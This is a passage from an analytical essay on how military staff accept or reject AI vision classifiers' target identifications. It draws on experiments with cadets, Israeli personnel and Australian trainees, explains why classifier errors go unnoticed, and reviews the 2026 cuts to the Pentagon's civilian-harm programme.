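These strikes show what people can get wrong unaided, and any criticism of machine identification has to take that into account. They don't give a human error rate, because investigators studied them for their disastrous outcomes and nobody has published a count of the vehicles that drone crews watched and correctly left alone. A fair comparison would show analysts and the road classifier the same traffic and check both against ground truth. It would also need to test analysts using the classifier, since that is how a headquarters would work, and their mistakes might differ from those of the analysts or the classifier alone.

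### How far the comparison with an informing tool goes

The Vincennes case is closer than the Patriot cases to that of a headquarters using the road classifier. Aegis supplied measurements, people interpreted them, and the captain had to decide whether to fire. The shared screen showed the tag "F-14" but not that the aircraft was climbing, much as a commander's map may show a red symbol without the score or video it is based on.

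The F/A-18 case applies least well to the road classifier, which has no launcher. In the F/A-18 case, the classification, the automatic mode and a ready launcher were enough to fire a missile. If the road classifier reports a truck that does not exist, people still have to notice the symbol, decide that it is hostile and ask for a strike, and each of them has a chance to find the mistake. But Hawley's argument applies to all of them, and adding more people does not help if they pass on the label without checking it.

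Air-defence crews also have less time than staff watching a road from a distant headquarters, and waiting a minute may kill them if the missile on the screen is real. Headquarters staff are usually in no such danger, so they would probably accept a doubtful label less readily than the Patriot crews did. But extra time alone does not prevent mistakes. The Vincennes crew had seven minutes, while the people following Ahmadi's car had about eight hours and became more convinced of their mistake.

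In other ways, vehicles on a road are harder to identify than aircraft. Airliners have transponders, timetables and assigned routes, and sailors and soldiers have still misidentified aircraft. A farm lorry has none of these, so the staff have fewer independent ways to check what it is.

Patriot classified aircraft by criteria that people had written down, so after the Tornado was lost, investigators could read those criteria and see that they were too broad. Investigators can run a trained classifier on thousands of pictures to find out which lorries it gets wrong, but it has no written criteria they can check to see why it called one of them military.

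## When do people follow a machine's identification, and when do they reject it?

People tend to follow a machine's identification when the machine has usually been right, when they are busy, and when checking would take effort. They tend to reject it when they have seen it fail, when they have already formed their own view, or when a mistake could kill civilians. The same analyst can accept a wrong label and dismiss a correct one in a single shift.

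### Attention, false alarms and workload

The better a classifier is, the fewer mistakes an analyst finds by checking it. If the road classifier is right 98 times in 100 and each check takes two minutes, the analyst spends an average of 100 minutes checking for every mistake found. It is reasonable to check less when other work is waiting. Psychologists call this *complacency*, though it is mostly a matter of where a busy person looks, not laziness. It becomes dangerous when the traffic changes and the classifier gets worse, because by then the analyst has stopped watching the video that would reveal the change.

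A more accurate tool can therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constantly high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. The accurate aid may still be the better choice. If a classifier makes 2 mistakes in 100 and a complacent analyst catches a quarter of them, 1.5 get through. If it makes 20 and a wary analyst catches three-quarters, 5 get through. (These numbers are invented.)

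Frequent false alarms make people more likely to reject a machine's identifications. On the invented road with 2,000 vehicles a day, 98 of the 134 vehicles labelled "military" were civilian. An analyst who checks every label sees nearly three civilian vehicles for each army one, and after a week may respond to new labels late or not at all. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. The analyst has good reason to doubt each label, since it is probably wrong, but an analyst who stops checking also misses the 36 army vehicles.

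Some psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which is responding when a machine raises an alert, from *reliance*, which in this narrower sense is carrying on undisturbed when it raises none. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) applies this distinction to measuring the use of automation. False alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance, although false alarms can damage both. On the bridge road, a miss can weaken reliance only if somebody finds out about it.

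Workload and time pressure make people depend more on the machine because they make it harder to check its identifications. An analyst who receives ten boxes a minute has six seconds for each, which is enough time to see that a box contains a lorry but not to rewind the video and find out that the lorry came from a farmyard.

The effect of danger is harder to predict. *Human-Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2012) found that people relied more heavily on automation in higher-risk scenarios. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent, which would have made the machine look better. A much larger Israeli experiment, described below, suggests the opposite.

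### Hidden soldiers, artillery and silent transponders

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, ran three studies with university students in Oklahoma. The students looked at pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first expected the aid to be trustworthy, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid.

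The researchers could reverse this by explaining why the aid might err, for example because the shading of a tree can take a human shape. Students given this explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation made the mistakes seem forgivable but didn't show the students which answers were wrong. The same could happen in a headquarters if a supplier explained that the road classifier confuses one make of farm lorry with an army truck. The staff could use that knowledge to check every lorry of that make, or they could dismiss each new mistake as a known problem.

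The kind of help a tool gives also affects how badly people do when it is wrong. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 participants to match enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. One version of the software only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended actions, ranging from a ranked list of the options to a single best choice. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another.

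When the software was right, people decided faster than without it. When software that was right 80 per cent of the time made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more with the three versions that made recommendations than with the one that organised information. When the software was right only 60 per cent of the time, its mistakes hurt performance with both kinds. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should give people tools for inspecting the raw data.

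The road classifier only informs, but it doesn't always offer the protection of the safer version, the information software, which left people with the facts they needed to work out the answer. An analyst with the video open is in a similar position to Rovira's information group. A platoon leader who sees only a red symbol on a map has the classifier's conclusion and no facts to check it against.

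In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable a tool is. Their work was part of a Canadian defence research project, and a closing report on that project, *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), describes the device they simulated. A soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

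The sensible response to a silent figure depends on how often silent figures are enemies. Suppose 80 of every 100 are enemies and 20 are friends, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The odds start at 4 to 1 for an enemy, so a soldier should hold fire only if the figure's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60 of every 100 are enemies, the odds are 3 to 2, and the appearance need only be more than one and a half times as likely for a friend. A soldier who relies on the device correctly therefore adjusts how much visual evidence it takes to shoot according to the proportion of silent figures who are enemies.

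The researchers measured reliance without asking participants about it. They used each participant's hits and false alarms to work out how readily that person fired, then compared this with the ideal. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those who were told adjusted their shooting more appropriately when its reliability changed. The others had difficulty estimating its reliability for themselves.

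Belief in the aid's reliability seems to have influenced reliance through trust. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely related. A commander may therefore need to do more than announce an accuracy figure. The figure also has to match conditions on the road. If civilians fled and the true predictive value dropped to 20 per cent, an announced value of 60 per cent would encourage too much reliance.

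In a later experiment in the Canadian project, people relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined its answer with its reliability. Laboratory aids differed from real prototypes in how they were switched on and how they gave their answers. Changing these features affected participants' trust, but generally not their reliance.

People also bring expectations unrelated to the tool. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. In some rounds the instructions warned of a general threat. After the warning, the reservists reported more hostile soldiers, but they were not significantly better at recognising real ones and raised slightly more false alarms. They had no machine advice, so the experiment can't show how a warning and a machine's label combine. But a staff that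 expects an attack may well accept a hostile label more readily.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Most of the laboratory participants were students or other volunteers, and military training might change how people treat advice. Kahn and colleagues tested this by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

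Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, then received advice and were told it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

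The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

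The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these rounds, including those with correct advice, where nobody could follow wrong advice. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice, so it is a better guide to what happens when a machine errs. Both figures roughly double, but the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues call the third row "algorithm aversion", but it almost certainly includes people who already agreed with the advice. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, and kept that answer after reading advice that it was friendly, would be counted there as not changing an answer after right advice. The researchers do not seem to have removed such cases, because the number of rounds in the table matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

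If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, and the cadets were as accurate as in practice, when they were right 77 per cent of the time, they would already have had the right answer in about 199 of those rounds. They would then have stuck to a wrong answer against right advice in about 30 of the 229 rounds, which is about 6 per cent of the 516, not 44. Time pressure probably made them less accurate than in practice, which would raise the figure. Even so, the table cannot support the claim that they rejected nearly half of the good advice they received, or the researchers' conclusion that rejecting right advice was far more common than following wrong advice.

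The low rate of following wrong advice is more solid, but it partly depends on how well people knew the aircraft. Civilians were right in 52 per cent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have no good reason to stick with their first answer when the machine disagrees. A gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

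The cadets also took account of whether the adviser had been tested, which the civilians mostly ignored. The advice came with a note that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the one still being tested. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets, who changed their answer in 6.1 per cent of rounds with a human and 6.5 per cent with an algorithm.

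People may be reluctant to take an algorithm's advice partly because they are reluctant to take advice from anyone. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants relied too little on both.

The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but doubted its accuracy. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI was on balance more accurate than people, by 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. Cadets were more likely than civilians to call AI dangerous, but also more likely to find it exciting.

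The difference between cadets and civilians cannot be confidently attributed to West Point's teaching, which includes AI and decision-making for all cadets, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does little harm because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. They are right about the aircraft, but the experiment measured how people react to advice from an "AI algorithm", and those words probably meant something different to a student who had used chatbots for two years. If civilians had been surveyed in 2025, some might have been warier than those in 2022, and others more trusting. The researchers accept that part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date.

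The cadets and civilians also differed in other ways. All the cadets came from one American institution, while the civilians came from countries as different as Sweden and China. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadet sample and 57 per cent of the civilian one. Cadets were offered a small course bonus for completing the survey, but fewer than half of those invited did so, and the more interested ones may have been more likely to reply.

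If education about AI had caused the difference, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors overall, but the statistical model showed no such effect. An earlier survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn did find that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and that those with the most knowledge were less prone to it. A short introductory course could therefore, in principle, increase automation bias.

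A direct test would compare cadets before and after training, or train only half of them. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could be effective, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). Many Maven users had their initial training before such courses existed.

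### A replica targeting system in Israel

Participants in the largest military experiment were more cautious towards machines than towards people. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in real targeting, then had participants judge possible strikes. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the intelligence on a target came from either an AI or human analysts, to test which participants would defer to more.

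*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The gap disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information.

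The second experiment's scenarios showed three pieces of source data, according to a reader who went through the paper in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The same reader points out that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Two officers can evidently reach different decisions on the same recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the machine.

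The comparison between sources is strong because it isolates the effect of believing that a machine produced the intelligence. But it does not by itself show that the participants were wrong to be cautious. An officer with good reason to think a machine's intelligence is weaker than a human analyst's would be sensible to approve fewer strikes based on it.

People can also be averse to the machine in this comparison and still approve too many of its proposals. Suppose human analysts and a machine each propose a set of strikes, only half of which are justified, and officers approve 80 per cent of the analysts' proposals and 70 per cent of the machine's. The officers favour the analysts but approve too many strikes from both. To detect this, researchers need scenarios with a known right answer, as in the aircraft task.

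For the same reason, closing the gap isn't obviously an improvement. According to the study's abstract, the explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which would help if people used the source data to separate good recommendations from bad ones. In Dzindolet's studies, though, an explanation raised reliance whether or not that reliance was warranted. Three pieces of data beside the canvas-covered truck might include a radio intercept that settles the identification, or they might only repeat in words what the model detected in the picture.

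Press reports that some operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds seem to contradict the experiment. Another reader of Schneier's blog asks whether people behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, which is possible. The reports and the experiment can also both be accurate, because an officer midway through a long campaign, with a queue of targets and a commander who wants results, is in a different situation from one answering a research survey. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on when each bias appears.

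### Labels on video in Australia

A 2024 experiment came closer to the way a vision classifier appears on a screen. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon and watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after positive identification of hostile intent.

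The stranger held either a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and either a gun or a phone in the other. In a third of the scenarios, the video had boxes with correct labels, like those of a real product called Athena AI. In another third the labels were wrong, and in the rest there were none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision.

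Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also point to the instructions, which warned that the labels could be wrong and may have led some trainees to ignore them altogether. Ignoring the labels would have been reasonable, because they were wrong in as many scenarios as they were right.

However, the trainees' own judgement was not especially reliable. In the clearer version of the first series, the published estimates imply that they made the right decision in about 93 per cent of clips with a rifle but only about 29 per cent of clips with a camera, where they usually shot the person. Correct labels could have helped a lot in the camera clips, but the trainees did not use them enough for the researchers to detect an improvement.

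The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The trainees were right about 70 per cent of the time on average in the same clips. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have raised this to 78 per cent or lowered it to 61. An eight-point change could matter a great deal to an army that makes thousands of such decisions. The trainees had little room to improve in the second series, where the clips were clearer and they were right about 95 per cent of the time regardless of the labels.

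The gunner's task also differs from the commander's. The trainees could see the stranger and the label together and had nothing else to watch. A commander who sees a truck only as a red symbol on a map has no direct view of it to trust instead, so ignoring the label would mean having no information about the truck.

### What senior officers say they would trust

The people who decide whether to buy and use these systems are usually older than cadets. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers, most between 36 and 55, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features of a product at random to estimate how much each one matters. The officers read nine descriptions of AI-enabled military technology in a fictional large war and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale.

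Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Officers trusted the most precise technology 0.11 more than the least precise. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount compared with none. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The highest death toll lowered trust by 0.31, more than a full step, compared with the lowest. Trust did not clearly differ between technologies used on the ground, in the air and in space.

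Officers were slightly more comfortable (by 0.07) with AI that collects intelligence than with AI that conducts strikes. This is encouraging for suppliers of tools that only inform, but it also suggests that officers may examine such tools less carefully. An officer who thinks of the road classifier as harmless intelligence software may give less thought to the strikes its labels lead to.

Precision affected the officers' ratings less than civilian deaths did, which suggests that the ratings combine expected performance with moral approval. Even a perfectly accurate tool can contribute to a strike that kills civilians, and regulation does not by itself make a label more accurate. The ratings are useful evidence of what officers will accept, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice a wrong label.

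Lushenko thinks the results contradict the view that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers have discriminating opinions about machines, but people can follow a tool even when they have a low opinion of it. Skitka's students underestimated their automated aid and still obeyed its wrong recommendations. Lushenko had already warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve tools they do not trust. They may do so because the enemy has a similar tool, a superior wants it, or the alternative is worse.

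### Where the experiments differ from a headquarters

The West Point participants judged each aircraft before they saw any advice. An analyst using a field classifier usually sees the truck already boxed and labeled. People who have already given an answer are probably less likely to follow bad advice and more likely to reject good advice, because they have an answer to defend. People who see the label first may never form an independent answer. The West Point figures could therefore understate how often an analyst would accept a wrong label on the bridge road. Researchers could test this by showing the same pictures to two groups, one that judges before seeing the label and one that judges after, but none of the military experiments described here did so.

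The machines in the American and Australian experiments were also wrong about half the time. Researchers need frequent errors, because a tool that failed once in 100 cases would almost never fail in a session of ten. But people grow complacent while a tool is right. A cadet who sees ten aircraft never meets a first wrong label after accepting 500 correct ones in a row, as an analyst might. These participants also lost very little by ignoring the machine, whereas an analyst who ignored a good classifier would fall behind within minutes.

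None of the military experiments measured omission errors. Kahn and colleagues say theirs could not, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Skitka's flying task is still better evidence, because students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. A military version would have people report the army trucks they see on a road while using a classifier that fails to draw boxes around some of them, and would count how many of the unboxed trucks people report.

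The sessions were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and limited sleep of a real crisis. Fatigue would probably make analysts accept more labels, since accepting usually takes less effort than investigating. Weeks of false alarms could have the opposite effect, and a tired analyst might stop opening the boxes at all, but a 12-minute survey cannot show which effect would be stronger.

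Finally, each participant decided alone. In a headquarters, an analyst may accept a doubtful label because an operations officer will look at it later, while the operations officer assumes that the analyst has checked it. Commanders also set rules about how confident staff must be in a machine before they act. Kahn and colleagues note that if such a rule tells staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error is organisational. An officer could follow the rule exactly, show no personal automation bias, and still report a farmer's lorry as an army truck.

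## Why can a classifier's faults go unnoticed?

People can discover a classifier's fault only by finding out what a vehicle really was and comparing that with the label. In a war, most vehicles go unchecked, and those that people do check are seldom the ones the classifier missed.

An analyst may spot and challenge a false alarm because it puts a symbol on the map. A miss leaves no symbol, so the staff see the same empty road on the map whether the enemy has stayed away or the classifier has stopped recognising the enemy's vehicles.

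The total number of symbols on the map gives little warning either. On the invented road with 2,000 vehicles a day, the classifier flags 134 vehicles, of which 36 are military and 98 civilian. Suppose the enemy repaints its trucks and the detection rate halves, from 90 per cent to 45. The classifier now misses 22 military vehicles a day instead of 4, but the map still shows 116 symbols because the 98 false alarms remain. A slow market day could also explain a drop of that size.

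People could catch some misses by watching the video themselves and talking about it, but they may do less of both once they have the tool. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less among themselves before deciding. On the bridge road, a miss may be noticed only if someone says something like "wasn't there a tanker back there?"

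The staff can also get evidence of a missed truck later, when the guns it supplied open fire. But they would have to trace the shells back to one truck on one road, and they could just as easily conclude that the ammunition came at night or by another route.

### Vehicles that nobody checks

To collect ground truth, somebody has to stop the vehicle, examine the wreck or learn about it from an independent source. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint stop all 134 flagged vehicles and wave the others through. They find 36 army vehicles, all flagged by the classifier, so its detection rate appears to be 100 per cent. The four army vehicles it missed were waved through and are not in the figures. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

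Behind enemy lines, where there is no checkpoint, an army may learn what a flagged vehicle was only if it strikes it. The vehicles it strikes are not typical, because staff choose the targets with the best supporting evidence. In the earlier example of a second, independent check, 37 of the 134 flagged vehicles passed, and 87 per cent of those were military. If the headquarters struck only those 37 and examined every wreck, it would record the tool as right 87 per cent of the time. A platoon leader who trusted an unchecked symbol because of that figure would be relying on a label that is right 27 per cent of the time.

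### What 300 random checks can find

The staff could look for misses by checking a random sample of the vehicles labelled civilian. There are 1,866 of these in a day, and 4 of them are military. An analyst could, for example, review the video of 300 of the 1,866 vehicles.

Each missed truck has a 300-in-1,866 chance, or about 16 per cent, of being in the sample, and so an 84 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all four are left out is about 0.84 to the fourth power, or 50 per cent. An analyst who spends ten hours checking the sample, at two minutes a check, will therefore find at least one missed truck only about half the time.

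If the analyst spreads the 300 checks over many such days, each check has a 4-in-1,866 chance of landing on a missed truck, and the chance of finding at least one is slightly lower:

1 − (1 − 4 ÷ 1,866)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47

False alarms are far easier to find than missed trucks. An analyst who checked five flagged vehicles at random would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one false alarm. The analyst would have to check about 980 of the day's vehicles to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the four missed trucks.

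Suppose the 300 checks find no errors. If 1 per cent of the vehicles labelled civilian were really military, the chance of a clean result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A clean result therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. On this road, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 19 missed army vehicles a day. The classifier would have caught 36 out of 55, or about 65 per cent, so a clean audit is only just enough to rule out a classifier that misses about a third of the army's vehicles.

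An audit that finds one missed truck isn't much more precise. It suggests about six misses in the day, but the true number could plausibly be anything from one to about 30.

These figures also overstate how well the audit works. They are correct only if the analyst recognises every missed truck in the sample, and the analyst is looking at the same video that the model got wrong. If the analyst recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in a single day's traffic falls from 50 per cent to about 29. The figures also depend on the model having drawn a rectangle around every vehicle. A truck without a rectangle isn't on the list of 1,866, so the audit can't sample it.

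### Averages and updates

A single accuracy figure can hide a complete failure in one place. In an example with ten districts, each with a road like this one, a classifier labels 94.9 per cent of all vehicles correctly. If it then misses all 40 army vehicles in one district, its overall accuracy falls only to 94.7 per cent, because army vehicles are such a small part of the traffic. The combined detection rate falls further, from 90 per cent to 81, but that looks like a mild decline everywhere. The map of the affected district still shows 98 military vehicles a day, all of which are actually civilian.

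An average over time can hide a classifier's faults. Shabibi and Croft (2026), in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, write that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in deserts such as western Iraq's, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for eleven months and 30 per cent of the time in the twelfth, its average for the year is 85 per cent, which would mislead a commander who arrived in the twelfth month.

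A software update can change which vehicles a classifier misses without changing its average detection rate. Suppose the old model missed four assorted army vehicles a day, and the new one misses the only four fuel tankers. The detection rate is still 90 per cent, the boxes are still yellow, and the map has as many symbols as before. But the map no longer shows the fuel tankers, which the commander needs to know about to judge how far the enemy can advance.

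Updates also make earlier audit checks out of date. An analyst who makes ten checks a day needs a month to complete 300. If the supplier changes the model every fortnight, the analyst never finishes auditing any version, and some of the staff's experience with the tool comes from versions they no longer have.

### When the strike report repeats the mistake

After a strike, staff assess what they hit. If nobody can reach the wreck, they may have only the drone video that led to the strike, and people who saw an army truck in it before are likely to see a burnt army truck afterwards. Outside evidence could correct them, but reviewers may discount it. They did so after Barisha, partly because photographs lacked metadata.

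Records from Gaza suggest that an army can wrongly count many of the people it kills as terrorists. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as "terrorists", although one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. It also cites a Haaretz investigation into 200 people killed in the Netzarim Corridor. The army's spokesman had counted them all as terrorists, but only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives.

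According to the magazine's intelligence sources, field reports like these probably fed a tally of about 17,000 dead militants that the army's Southern Command kept in late 2024. In a separate database, military intelligence linked each death it considered certain to a specific piece of intelligence. In May 2025 that database listed about 8,900 militants as killed or "probably dead".

The army first sent a statement that didn't dispute the magazine's figures, then called them incorrect and said it cross-checks various sources. The gap between the two tallies shows how much a count can shrink when each entry needs its own evidence. The gap is not a count of civilians, because an unarmed man can be a fighter and the database omits fighters whom nobody could name.

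Soldiers and their commanders wrote those field reports, and the magazine mentions no classifier. Itzhak Brik, a retired Israeli general, blames a culture that treated the number killed as a measure of success. But a report of "one military truck destroyed" could enter the files in the same way, and engineers could later use those files to train the next model.

Suppose a headquarters strikes ten white pickups, four of which belong to farmers, and records all ten as military. If engineers add the ten pictures to the training data, the next model will flag more white pickups, and the headquarters will strike more of them and again record them as military. Army trucks that the classifier missed also go into the training data as "civilian", because nobody corrected the label. When engineers test the new model against these records, its accuracy appears to improve. This example is hypothetical,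 and engineers can prevent this failure if they know which labels rest on independent evidence.

### Was a classifier involved?

Even when an army admits that it killed a civilian, it may not know whether a classifier contributed. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US military struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to identify possible threats and that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

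Shabibi and Croft asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true if the file on the strike doesn't mention software, but then the first is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

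An assessment of civilian harm may well not mention the classifier. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US assessments, says that they examine whether civilians were harmed and not the technology behind the choice of target. A reviewer can therefore acknowledge a death without anyone learning that a model needs correcting.

An investigator would learn little from a box on the form marked "AI used". The classifier might have labelled the car, drawn a drone to that street an hour earlier, or added one to a count that made the street look important. To tell these apart, the investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what score it gave and what the officer saw on the display. NGA's "machine-generated" border would help with strikes after 2025, if it stays with the information as it passes from the agency's product to the target file.

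### The 2026 inspector general's review

The US military had started to build institutions that could have collected such evidence. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of 2022 set 133 tasks, due by the end of September 2025. They included creating a centre of experts and a shared database of harm to civilians, and using "red teams" more widely. These are independent groups that challenge a plan and can catch a mistaken identification before a strike.

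The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May 2026. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September it had fully completed none, and some earlier progress had been lost. The steering committee of senior officials had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped funding the red-team instructors and the database, which had been on track to open on 1 October 2025. Many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs.

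The reversal followed two proposals in February 2025, one from the Pentagon's acting policy chief and one from the Secretary of the Army, to shrink or abolish parts of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but some commands had stopped work anyway. Hiring was already slow before the proposals, and the committee had taken until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for each task. It tracked progress through a tool in which units reported on themselves, and an official told the reviewers that the tool's data was incomplete and inaccurate, which left the committee without reliable information about its own programme.

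One of the plan's tasks was for the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General judged that the work might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed this. Without agreed terms, an analyst who doubts a classifier's label has no reliable way to tell a commander how strong that doubt is.

The policy chief replied that the department was obeying the law, since it had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. The chief saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested to Congress that restructuring had caused some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

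Others thought the review was too gentle. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). Just Security reports concerns about the inspector general's political independence after the office's previous head was dismissed, but adds that many of the findings match earlier research by an outside group. The central facts, such as the lapsed meetings and the unfunded database, are the same whatever anyone's motives were.

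The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Across the military, the number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that top commanders had opposed the cuts. At the end of August 2026, a proposal to raise the number of specialists to about 70 was waiting for Hegseth's approval.

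In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, and that the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though these were unconfirmed reports. The small number of investigations does not show that mistakes were rare. It also makes a fault in a classifier very hard to find, because one farm lorry mistaken for an army truck looks like bad luck. Somebody has to compare 20 such cases to notice that all the lorries were the same make, and the abandoned database might have made that possible.

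Reports from outside the military can also fail to reach it. The Intercept reports that after the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no procedure for receiving it.

A command may also find a problem and not disclose it. Southern Command paused its strikes on suspected drug boats in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures, and resumed them in August with new guidance on identifying boats before an attack. When The Daily Beast asked what had changed, the command said that the findings were internal (*Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*). Secrecy may be justified while the strikes continue, but it keeps outsiders from judging whether the new guidance fixed anything.

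### Faults that surface quickly

People notice some faults within hours or days. Operators can spot an absurd label on a screen they are already watching, as they did in Somalia when Maven mistook clouds for school buses. People complain about a jump in false alarms because it wastes their time. Armed forces also keep track of their own people, so when the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the Royal Air Force knew that two of its airmen had not come back, regardless of what the battery's display had shown.

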